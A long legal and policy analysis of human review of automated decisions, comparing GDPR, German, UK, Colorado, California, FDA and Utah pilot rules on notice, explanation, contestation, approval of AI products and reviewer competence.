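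A question can be difficult even when the authority has no margin of judgement in the legal sense. German statutes contain vague terms such as "unreliable", which can be a ground for banning someone from running a business. Courts normally decide for themselves what such a term means in a particular case, so the authority has no such margin. The restriction in Section 35a on automating decisions that involve a margin of judgement would therefore not prevent a machine from deciding who is unreliable. The protection comes from the section's other condition, which requires the legislature to first pass a rule allowing the automation.

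Section 35a also does not cover everything German authorities do. Tax offices have their own rule for automated assessments. Social security agencies have a separate rule, which lets them automate a decision unless the case gives an official a reason to handle it.

The same Act gives people fewer procedural rights when an authority automates a decision. Under section 28, an authority may skip the usual hearing before it issues an act with the help of automatic equipment, and under section 39 it may leave out the reasons if the circumstances do not call for them. Section 24, however, requires the authority to consider facts a person has reported that are relevant to their case and that the automated process would miss. If an online form has a box for special circumstances, the authority must make sure that a person or a system acts on what people write there.

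Germany strictly limits which decisions an authority may automate but lets it give the person fewer rights before the decision, while the UK allows far more automation and relies on the person to use their rights afterwards. Germany's Section 35a addresses the concern that officials should exercise their discretion themselves, but not whether the software has the facts right.

### Notice

The GDPR requires an organisation that makes solely automated decisions about people to tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. The organisation normally gives this notice when it collects the data, usually in a privacy policy. It has not made a decision at that point, so the notice can describe the system only in general terms. According to Rijo, most people learn of such a decision by using their right of access, which lets anyone ask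 an organisation what data it holds about them.

People have to suspect that a decision was automated before they have a reason to ask about it, and a rejected job applicant may have no idea that software was involved. Article 22C of the UK GDPR requires organisations to give people information about automated decisions made about them, which is more useful than a general warning.

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires notice after a bad result, even if the person affected doesn't request it. The Colorado General Assembly's summary of the Act, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, says that after an "adverse outcome", a deployer must send a plain-language description of the system's role within 30 days. The Act itself, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, defines this term to include refusals, terminations and decisions that materially reduce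 something. Someone who gets a smaller benefit than they should can therefore qualify too.

Thirty days is a reasonable time to explain a rejected loan application, but too long in urgent cases. The dismissed worker whom a law firm's AI assistant turned away had ten days left to raise a grievance, so even an accurate description of the assistant's role would have been no use if it had arrived on day 29.

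### What an explanation must contain

In Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the EU Court set out what people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to give a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that CK could not afford it. CK asked how the agency had reached this result, and the agency relied on trade secrecy to protect its method.

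The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that CK could understand which personal data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. It might be enough to tell CK how different data would have changed the result. For example, an agency could say that the applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment.

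That kind of explanation lets the applicant check whether the missed payment happened and see what to change before applying again. But it does not show whether the model is fair. An applicant who learns that a different postcode would have changed the result has found something worth challenging, but an agency that chooses which comparisons to disclose may not mention the postcode.

The Court also held that an organisation cannot refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. The organisation must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in the particular case. According to Rijo, an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and ordered a credit agency to provide a proper explanation within four weeks. By then, CK's dispute over a €10 contract had gone through the data protection authority, two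 Austrian courts and the EU Court of Justice. Few customers would pursue a case that far, but later customers benefit from the ruling.

If a human takes a meaningful part in the decision, the GDPR may not oblige the organisation to explain the score, even if the score strongly influenced the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It gives a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer of a high-risk system, covering the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

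The right in Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a human was also involved. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, education, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk, but the right will be of little use until the Act's high-risk rules apply. It also does not apply where other EU law provides a similar right, so CK would still have relied on the GDPR.

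Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer, which may face the same problem as the lender in the SCHUFA case. A bank that buys a high-risk scoring system may learn little from the provider about how the system works. It can describe the system's role, such as that a score below 60 led to a refusal, but it may not know why the applicant scored 54. The courts would have to decide whether that explanation gives the "main elements" of the bank's decision.

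A description of the system can also be too vague to help. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student in Texas, filed on Colorado's draft rules in October 2026. If an employer says only that it considered "employment information", the applicant does not know what to investigate. If the employer says its records show four months of relevant experience against a minimum of 12, the applicant can look for a missing job, question how the employer applied the criterion, or argue that other experience should count.

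Thornhill also separates the factors behind the output from the organisation's reasons for acting on it. A recruiter may reject an applicant because of a low score, and the score may be low because of a gap in employment. An applicant who learns only one of these facts cannot properly challenge the decision.

### A chance to answer

Article 22(3) of the GDPR lets the person express their point of view and contest the decision, and British law has similar rights. People usually use these rights after the decision, and neither law automatically suspends it during the challenge. Someone who contests the loss of a benefit may go without the money until the organisation replies. The GDPR generally allows one month for that reply, and two more if the request is complex. Thornhill proposes in a comment that Colorado protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, but does not claim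 that the Act already requires this.

Colorado also gives people a right to correct factually incorrect personal data that the system used. This would help someone whose file contains the debts of another person with the same name. It would not have helped the Michigan claimant, because the pay figures were correct and the error was in the software's inference from them. A right to *contest the decision* covers errors in both the data and the inference.

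### Human review on request

The four regimes differ in who can ask for a human and when an organisation can avoid providing one.

| Law | Who can get human review? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | People subject to a solely automated decision that relies on a contract or consent | If a law authorises the decision, that law sets the safeguards |
| UK GDPR | People subject to a solely automated significant decision | No right if a human was already meaningfully involved |
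| California's privacy regulations | People whose business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Some hiring and work decisions are exempt |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | People with an adverse outcome that an output materially influenced | Only as far as review is commercially reasonable |

Under the British limit, organisations can have a person examine each case before the decision, or automate the decision and provide review afterwards. Review after a complaint does not turn the original decision into a human one. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and looks at an individual case only if the customer objects. It treats the bank's decisions as solely automated.

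From 1 January 2027, California's regulations normally require a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision to let people opt out of its use. The business can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

Opt-outs and appeals help different people. Opting out spares a person from having to get a bad result first, which helps someone who knows their case is unusual, such as an applicant with a long career break for illness. But they must decide before seeing the result, and most people cannot tell whether a human or the software would treat them better. An appeal is easier to use because the person already knows the result was bad. A business that offers an opt-out must run a second process for anyone who asks, including people the software would have approved, so many businesses will probably choose to offer an appeal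 instead.

Some people in California will have no right to opt out or to appeal. A business does not have to offer an opt-out for a hiring decision if it uses the technology solely to assess how well someone would do the job, and the technology works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. A similar exemption covers the allocation of work and pay. The applicant who scored 83 could therefore have neither right, depending on how well the employer had tested the software.

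Colorado's right is wider because it also covers decisions that are not solely automated. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, a law firm's summary, explains that a trained person with the authority to change the decision must conduct the review. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence and know enough about the output to understand its purpose, limits and main factors, and may not default to it. A reviewer who confirms a rejection after looking only at the same low score would not meet this standard.

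However, the organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A small landlord with one vacancy would find it hard to argue that a second look was too expensive. A company that rejects 100,000 applicants a year might argue that, although it has more money and its mistakes affect more people. If courts accept the argument, a company could weaken the right to human review by automating more decisions. Courts could instead compare the cost of each review with what the person stands to lose, which would fit the purpose of the Act better.

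### Before the decision or on request

Review on request takes less staff time than review of every case because most people do not ask. Suppose a lender's software refuses 2,000 applications, 200 of them wrongly. If staff spend half an hour reviewing each refusal before it takes effect, the work takes 1,000 hours. Suppose instead that they review refusals only on request, and that 20 percent of the wrongly refused applicants and 5 percent of the rightly refused ones ask. Staff then do 130 reviews in 65 hours, but 160 of the wrongly refused applicants never get a review.

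The percentages are invented, but Michigan shows that such a gap can be large. Nobody had appealed any of the roughly 44,000 fraud findings that the state reversed in its later review, so review on request would have left them in place. The figures do not show what share of all accused claimants appealed, or why the others did not. Some may not have understood the accusation, and others may have thought they could not win. Huq worries that people with more money and education appeal more often. If they do, the gap would be wider among people who claim benefits, who tend to have little of either.

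Good figures on cost are scarce. Nevada's plan to cut the time for a benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes suggests how much staff time full human consideration takes and how tempting it is to cut that time. In Colorado, Crenshaw complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Without one, nobody can say how much of the cost would come from human review. The Chamber of Commerce wanted at least a year to prepare, or staged deadlines.

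Review before a decision spreads a short delay over everyone whose case is reviewed, while review afterwards leaves the longest wait to people who have already suffered a wrong decision. An official's review of a flagged Universal Credit advance typically adds a day, while the Michigan claimant needed a year and a half to clear her name. The two periods are not directly comparable, because checking an advance is much simpler than resolving a dispute over fraud.

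Besides costing less, review on request lets the reviewer hear from the person affected. An organisation could get the same benefit earlier by inviting people to respond before a refusal takes effect, although this adds delay and some people will not reply.

The same system can also use both kinds of review, with a check before any refusal that would do lasting harm, such as stopping someone's only income, and review on request for all other decisions.

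Neither arrangement finds mistakes that go unreported in decisions nobody checked beforehand. An organisation can look for these by reopening a random sample of cases. If 10 percent of the sampled refusals were wrong, a similar share of the others probably were too, and the organisation can correct the system and go back to the people affected. Michigan did something similar on a larger scale, but only after its software had been making accusations for almost two years.

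## Approved products that may act without case-by-case review

An organisation or regulator can examine a whole system before anyone relies on it, instead of having a person check each output. The approval covers one defined use and requires testing, limits, monitoring and a way to stop the system. A system approved this way is a risk-managed product. This approach suits large numbers of similar decisions, such as routine tax assessments, where a reviewer would have only a few minutes for each. Approval does not replace data protection law, so a product that makes serious decisions about people in the EU still needs to meet one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

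### Chatbots and purpose-built systems

Many public bodies have special rules for generative AI. The State of Oregon tells staff that its output must never be used without human review or "to arrive at a final decision". The milder *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance* from Public Health Wales says that generative AI should not be the sole decision-maker, especially in critical or regulated settings.

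Maryland wrote a similar ban but limited it to one type of product. *Interim Guidance for the Responsible Use of Commercial Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Savage, 2024) barred state employees from using "commercial, off-the-shelf GenAI tools to make sensitive decisions" about matters such as benefits, hiring and enforcement. It also stated that "customized software or services through an IT procurement process are not covered". Under this guidance, a caseworker could not use ChatGPT to decide whether someone qualifies for a benefit, but the agency could buy a system that assesses claims, subject to any other rules that apply.

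An agency can measure how often a system built to assess claims is wrong, which it can't do for a caseworker's questions to a chatbot, even if both tools use the same language model. The claims system receives the same kinds of information in the same form each time, so the agency can test it on 1,000 old cases. If it gets 20 wrong, the agency can decide whether that is acceptable. A caseworker who types a question into a chatbot makes up the task on the spot. Nobody has measured how often the chatbot gets that question right, the next caseworker will word it differently, and nobody collects the mistakes. *Use and outputs*, guidance from New Zealand's business ministry, MBIE, warns that even the same prompt is likely to produce different answers.

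Maryland's guidance relies on procurement to separate the two, but an agency can buy a system without testing it. Michigan's fraud software was built for a single agency and was still wrong in most of the cases that the state later reviewed. The California Correctional Health Care Services' *Health Care Department Operations Manual* instead prohibits staff from connecting a generative AI tool to health records or clinical decision systems without a risk assessment and approval from the chief information officer and, where applicable, an equivalent chief medical officer. Even after approval, licensed health care staff must oversee clinical uses, so the tool may not act alone.

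Some bodies allow no exceptions to case-by-case review. The Georgia Department of Community Health's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* policy requires prior approval even for AI embedded in ordinary business software, and a person must review every output before anyone acts on it. Taken literally, the policy would require an employee to check each message that a machine learning spam filter blocks. Staff are unlikely to follow such a rule for long and may become careless about more important reviews.

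MBIE bases the amount of review on how reliable the system has proved and how much inaccuracy the business can tolerate. It says a person should always be involved in big decisions about money, health or the law, but accepts that this person may review only the high-risk or low-confidence results.

### German tax assessments

German tax offices often had less than 20 minutes to check an employee's tax return, according to Kube's (2021) lecture slides in *Steuer 4.0*. Kube adds that tax law suits algorithms because it is largely numerical. Tax was the main reason for the 2016 reform that also produced Germany's general rule on automated administrative acts.

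Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, lets tax offices issue, correct or cancel an assessment "ausschließlich automationsgestützt" (entirely by automated means), but only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The software uses the information the office already holds and what the taxpayer has declared.

Section 88(5) lets the offices use a risk management system to find the cases that need an official. The system compares each return with rules about what is unusual or likely to be wrong, and the office may take the cost of checking into account. The Code sets four minimum conditions:

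- officials fully examine a sufficient number of cases chosen at random;
- officials examine the cases that the system picks out;
- officials can choose other cases for a full examination;
- the authorities regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

Taxpayers can also get an official to look at their return. The form has a field for facts that do not fit the standard questions, and filling it in counts as a reason for an official to handle that part of the case. To use the field, the taxpayer has to realise that their situation is unusual.

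Random selection finds errors that the rules miss. Suppose the system flags anyone who claims to commute more than 100 kilometres. If thousands of people live 15 kilometres from work and claim 30, it flags none of them. An office that examined only flagged returns would never learn about the problem, but a random sample would reveal it. The Code does not say how many cases are "sufficient", so an understaffed office can be tempted to keep the sample small.

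Schmidt (2021), in *Können behördliche Algorithmen subsummieren*, points out that the law does not define a tax risk. The term could mean a wrong assessment that costs the state or the taxpayer money, or any departure from the rules by a taxpayer. A system built on the second definition would look for exaggerated deductions but not for forgotten ones. In a 2016 submission to the German parliament, Brandt argued that the authorities must establish the facts so that people pay what they owe, no less "but also not more". On that view, the system should look for both exaggerated and forgotten deductions.

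Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. The services union ver.di noted in its submission that the instructions and checking parameters would not be published, and the Code allows this where publication could endanger uniform and lawful taxation. Some secrecy is justified, because if people knew that offices never checked claims below €500, many would claim €499. But it also prevents researchers from finding out whether the system checks some groups more than others.

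A taxpayer who disagrees with an assessment normally has one month to object. Most mistakes cost money that the tax office can repay, which makes tax a relatively safe field for automation. Taxpayers who overpay without noticing are the least protected.

### Medical software in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 statute removed certain tools that advise health professionals from the legal definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies it. The tool must meet all four of these conditions:

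- it does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

A tool that meets these conditions needs no FDA authorisation. One that fails any of them is a device, and its maker may have to prove it is safe and effective before selling it, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software. Product approval therefore partly substitutes for individual review, and the maker has to show more in advance when clinicians are less able to check the tool's output.

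For the fourth condition, FDA (2026) recommends that the maker describe in plain language who the tool is for, what data it needs, how it was developed and how well it performed in studies. The tool should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. A doctor who sees only "high risk: 83" cannot review the basis for that number.

The FDA also does not consider tools for urgent decisions to meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review and people rely more on software under pressure. It would not enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The rules would apply if the same tool predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*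 (2026) notes that the agency has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, so the maker of a tool that predicts two weeks ahead has to guess whether the rules apply.

The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the first revision without asking for public comment, and that its commissioner wanted to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Under the current version, the FDA tolerates a tool that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. That is reasonable when the alternatives really are wrong, but the software has already made that judgment, and a doctor who sees only one option has nothing to compare it with.

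Most AI medical devices are used alongside a clinician. For example, when software marks a suspicious spot on a scan, a radiologist normally still reads the scan. A smaller group of devices may give a result without a clinician's reading. The FDA authorised the first, IDx-DR, in April 2018. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office photograph the eyes of a patient with diabetes, and the software checks the images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The result is a recommendation either to see an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months.

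The maker tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. It detected about 87 percent of the people who had more than mild disease and gave a correct negative result to about 90 percent of the others. At those rates, if 100 out of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 90 people who did not have it. Those 90 would spend some time and money on a needless visit to a specialist, but the 13 could go another year without treatment. Even so, patients who would otherwise have had no eye test are better off.

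The authorisation covered only this disease in adults with diabetes, so a negative result did not mean that the patient's eyes were healthy in general. The authorisation excluded people who already had symptoms such as persistent vision loss, and pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a rule for one company while that company tests an AI product. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers "one named company, one described product, and one defined set of tasks". An agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions, and the office can end it at any time.

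In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began using an app to prescribe acne treatments in Utah under one of these agreements. Adults prove their identity, answer health questions and scan their face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription (Lund, 2026, *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*). The app also scores how severe the acne is, and patients with severe or complex cases go to a human doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

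The app may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients put on their skin, such as azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a strong acne drug that can cause birth defects. The app must block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with a known reason to avoid the treatment.

Physicians' involvement decreases in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
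|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | Not stated |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the app and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the app never miss a "hard stop", meaning a case in which its rules forbid a prescription. The company must report any severe adverse event or critical failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

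One hundred patients are too few to prove that the app is safe. Even if 3 percent of patients had a serious reaction, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none among the first 100. This matters less for acne creams whose side effects doctors already understand than it would for a new drug. A more realistic danger is that the app prescribes to someone it should have excluded. Only two or three of the first 100 patients might be pregnant, so the pilot would barely test the rule against prescribing to pregnant patients unless someone also tried it on invented cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that independent auditors test the safeguards in its pilots.

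The 95 percent target measures agreement with the app, not whether the treatment was right. Two doctors can disagree about the same patient and both be reasonable. Since two physicians assess each case separately in the first stage, the state could measure how often they agree with each other. If they agreed in only 93 percent of cases, it would be odd to require 95 percent agreement with the app, and reaching that target might suggest that the physicians were simply following the app.

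Every prescription carries the name of a licensed physician who is responsible for it, even in the third stage, when that physician may never have seen the case. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm caused by the app's outputs. A harmed patient can therefore still sue the company, which has more control over the app than the named physician does.

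Utah can relax only its own rules. The FDA considers software a device if it analyses a picture for a medical purpose or gives treatment recommendations to patients. The acne app seems to do both. The agreement makes the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. Researchers have raised the same question of federal permission about an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that they also see risks with drugs that need frequent dose changes and with patients whose health can change quickly.

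### What an approval has to include

Regulators tend to ask for more safeguards when nobody reviews individual outputs. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency applies its AI policy to uses whose outputs could significantly affect the public without human review. The Jersey Financial Services Commission's *Guidance on the use of AI in Jersey's financial services sector* (2026) suggests stronger controls for important systems that can act without a person approving the action at the time.

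The German and Utah arrangements have many of the same elements, but Utah specifies more of them:

| Element | German tax assessment | Utah acne pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Assessing tax from the return and data on file | Treating mild to moderate acne in adults |
| Validation on the people affected | Section 88(5) sets no test before use | Physicians check every prescription for the first 100 patients |
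| Limits | No full automation if there is a reason for an official to act | A short list of skin treatments |
| Referral rules | Flagged returns and unusual facts go to an official | Severe acne and other exclusions lead to a refusal or a physician |
| Sampling | Random cases, with no fixed number | 10 percent a month in the third stage |
| Monitoring | Regular checks that the system achieves its aims | Monthly and quarterly reports, and outside audits |
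| Named owner | The tax authority | The company and a named physician |
| Stop | Not specified in section 88(5) | A severe event brings back full review |

A defined use comes first because the other elements depend on it. Nobody can measure an error rate without knowing what the system is supposed to do and for whom. Validation must then involve people like those the system will affect. A lending model that performed well in London may do badly in Jersey, where incomes and credit records differ. The Jersey Financial Services Commission warns about models trained mainly on data from other places.

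Limits and referral rules both keep the system away from cases it cannot handle, but referral rules depend on accurate information from the patient. A rule that refers pregnant patients fails if a patient answers incorrectly or does not yet know about the pregnancy, whereas a limit on which drugs the app can prescribe works whatever the patient says. A doctor in a clinic may have the same problem, but could notice hesitation and ask again. The most dangerous options should therefore be unavailable to the system, as isotretinoin is in Utah.

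Sampling shows how well the system performs overall but does little to protect individual patients. Suppose the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 10 are wrong. A random 10 percent sample would include one of the 10 on average, and would have about a 35 percent chance of including none. Over a year the samples would reveal the problem. Meanwhile, most of the patients with a wrong prescription would have to notice the error themselves.

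The owner needs to be a person or body with the power to act on bad results. The Jersey Financial Services Commission recommends that firms keep a register showing what each important system does, what data it uses and who is responsible for its oversight. Naming someone there achieves little if that person cannot suspend the system without permission from the manager whose targets depend on it.

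A stop also requires people who can take over. In one of Jersey's example scenarios, a tool that looks for warning signs in new customers' documents goes offline, and the firm keeps accepting customers without the checks. Utah's rule on returning to full review could instead cause delays. A company with 2,000 prescriptions a month needs physicians to review only 200 of them at the 10 percent stage, but would need them to review all 2,000 after a severe event. Patients would have to wait unless the company had arranged for extra physicians in advance.

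### When the product or its use changes

An approval is evidence only for the uses that were tested. A clinic with a camera but no specialist could easily run the eye-disease software on a patient with blurred vision. The patient might get a negative result and go home reassured, although the software had not checked for other causes of blurred vision. Utah's agreement forbids the company to offer anything outside its approved proposal, but it cannot prevent patients from misusing the app, for instance by scanning a rash that is not acne.

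Employers and public agencies often extend a system's use gradually. For example, a council might buy software to decide which benefit claims to check first, and later start suspending payments based on its scores. An error that once caused an unnecessary check would then leave someone without money. The original tests measured how often the scores were wrong, but did not establish whether that error rate is acceptable for suspending payments. The council would therefore need a new approval even though the software had not changed.

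The system can also get worse while its use stays the same, a problem called model drift. In another scenario from the Jersey Financial Services Commission, a fraud model performs well at first, but criminals change their methods and the firm notices only after a major fraud. The guidance suggests tracking both missed frauds and false alarms, setting a threshold for action, and increasing human review when performance drops.

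A new version of the language model inside an approved product may be better on average and still make new mistakes in the approved task, which tests of the old version would not show. An approval should therefore specify the version it covers and the changes that require another test. US law lets device makers agree with the FDA in advance on certain future changes, so that they don't need a full new application for each one. This works only for changes the maker can foresee.

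An organisation that buys its AI from a supplier may not know when it is updated. Jersey's guidance recommends that contracts provide access to information and notice of incidents, and they should also cover changes to the model. A simple precaution is to keep a few hundred cases with known answers and run them through the system regularly. If the system's answers change, the owner can stop it and investigate.

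### Good averages and interested approvers

A system can meet its overall target and still fail badly for a minority. Suppose the acne app has 1,000 patients, and physicians agree with it in 97 percent of cases for the 900 with lighter skin but only 80 percent for the 100 with darker skin, on which redness is harder to see. Overall agreement is 95.3 percent, enough to pass. The first stage might include only ten patients with darker skin, and two disagreements among ten could be chance. To find out whether the app does worse for these patients, the company would have to recruit more of them or keep full review for them longer.

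Utah made a change of this kind in the Doctronic pilot. At first, the software could move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that the revised agreement requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medications. Under the original rule, hundreds of easy renewals of a common drug could have led to lighter review for drugs the software had hardly handled. Separate counts would also work for groups of patients.

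Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results from that pilot. Over five months, the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that a physician would not have approved. Some of the disagreements may have been minor, and the sample was small. All the reviewing physicians worked with Doctronic, which stood to benefit from good results. The state has since started an independent review.

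Utah's medical board and state officials openly disagreed about who should judge safety. On 20 April 2026, the board, which licenses the state's physicians, strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state replied the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials said that the software had to refer complex cases to a physician and that the state had no interest in any company's finances. The health law scholar Michelle Mello considered the safeguards meaningful, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

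The state may have no money at stake, but its AI office has a duty to foster innovation, and a successful pilot would help it show results. The board is not neutral either, since the software could replace some of the work of the physicians it licenses. But the board knows a great deal about how prescribing goes wrong, and it now has a working group that examines new proposals. The office also plans to have third-party evaluators examine each one. Their independence will depend partly on who pays them and whether they can choose which cases to inspect.

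IDx-DR's maker paid for the trial of its own product, but the FDA could examine the results and refuse authorisation. Conflicts of interest can be worse elsewhere. A financial firm in Jersey generally approves its own AI systems, because the regulator's guidance creates no new requirements, and it saves the cost of staff it no longer needs. German tax authorities decide how closely to check the assessments that bring in the state's revenue, and they need not publish their criteria. An agency that approves its own benefits software could get a check similar to the FDA's by letting an outside auditor draw the random sample and publish the error rate for each group of claimants.

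## What a reviewer must be able to do

A reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's data protection authorities set these requirements in their guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR, revised in February 2018 and quoted by Spain's authority, the AEPD, in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. The guidelines also require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". A signature on a decision does not show that anyone examined the case. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if staff routinely apply an automatic profile without influencing the result.

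The 2018 guidelines set three criteria for a reviewer: authority, competence and information. The AEPD adds time and independence. A reviewer needs all five. For example, an expert with full authority and a complete file can do little in ten seconds.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it describes twelve mistaken assumptions about reviewers and the systems they check. One is that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises the system. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it were acting alone.

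The EDPS followed this with the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The checklist suggests what an organisation could show to a regulator or a court, though it is not a test of legal compliance. The table draws on it and separates evidence that is easy to produce from evidence that shows more about what reviewers do.

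| Criterion | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A policy that allows overrides | A job description that includes overriding, and a log of actual overrides |
| Competence | A certificate of attendance at a course | Reviewers who can explain the output and say when it is unreliable |
| Information | A screen that shows the score and its main factors | Access to the original documents, and records of what reviewers consulted |
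| Time | A recommended number of minutes per case | A maximum workload, set by how long the files take to read |
| Independence | A statement that staff are free to disagree | Targets that do not reward agreement, and no penalties for staff who disagreed |

### Authority

Some people who handle a decision have no power to change it. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole. The report on the prisoner includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending, and a judge decides. A prison officer carries out the judge's decision but cannot change it or the prediction, so the officer's involvement does not count as review.

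Some reviewers have formal authority to override an AI output but cannot use it freely. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A less obvious obstacle is a system that lets a reviewer agree with one click but requires a form and a signature to disagree.

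Reviewers must also be able to use their authority before the decision takes effect. The UK regulator, the ICO, says in its draft guidance of March 2026 that the human must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the result can still change. Designing the system does not count, because the designer has not seen any particular case. The AEPD mentions decisions that take effect too quickly for anyone to step in, such as whether someone may board a flight. An official may have the authority to overturn a refusal, but doing so an hour after departure is too late for the passenger to take that flight.

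A log with no overrides does not prove that reviewers lack authority, because the system may have been right each time. But an organisation that has processed 50,000 cases and cannot show one changed result should expect questions about whether its reviewers can overrule the system.

### Competence

A reviewer needs to know both the subject of the decision and the AI system. The AEPD would expect a health professional from the relevant specialty to review an automated diagnosis. The ICO wants reviewers to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A heart specialist may not know that a model was trained on data from patients much younger than the one being diagnosed, while an engineer who knows this cannot judge whether the diagnosis fits the symptoms.

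The EDPS argues that reviewers won't necessarily know what to do. In the Basque Country, police used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner, and courts later began using it too. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results, and in some cases followed them uncritically. Its designers built it for police work, so judges also had to understand how far a police assessment could answer the question before the court.

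The EDPS recommends showing reviewers real examples of the system's failures and telling them which errors do more harm. A bank's reviewer might need to watch for legitimate payments that the system flags as fraud, while a reviewer of cancer scans should worry more about missed tumours. If an update changes how the system works, what reviewers learned about its weaknesses may become useless or even misleading, so the EDPS tells institutions in its checklist to reassess their oversight arrangements after each update.

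### Information

The ICO expects reviewers to consider the data and factors on which the decision was based. The AEPD's standard also covers information the system did not use but the reviewer thinks necessary for the case.

The difference can decide a case. In an ICO example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. But if the employee's supervisor had agreed to a later start, the clocking-in data would not show it, just as the warehouse scanner log did not show the broken conveyor belt. The AEPD's version of the criterion requires that the manager be able to find out about such an agreement.

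Public officials in the UK may also have to ask whether the system itself is any good. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, bases this argument on a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, under which an official must take reasonable steps to get the information a decision requires. (He is not the Huq who opposes a general right to a human decision.) A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary ordered it to carry out an earlier plan to abolish selection, partly because teachers were threatening not to help choose the pupils. Lord Diplock found that the education secretary had never established whether the council could manage without the teachers' help.

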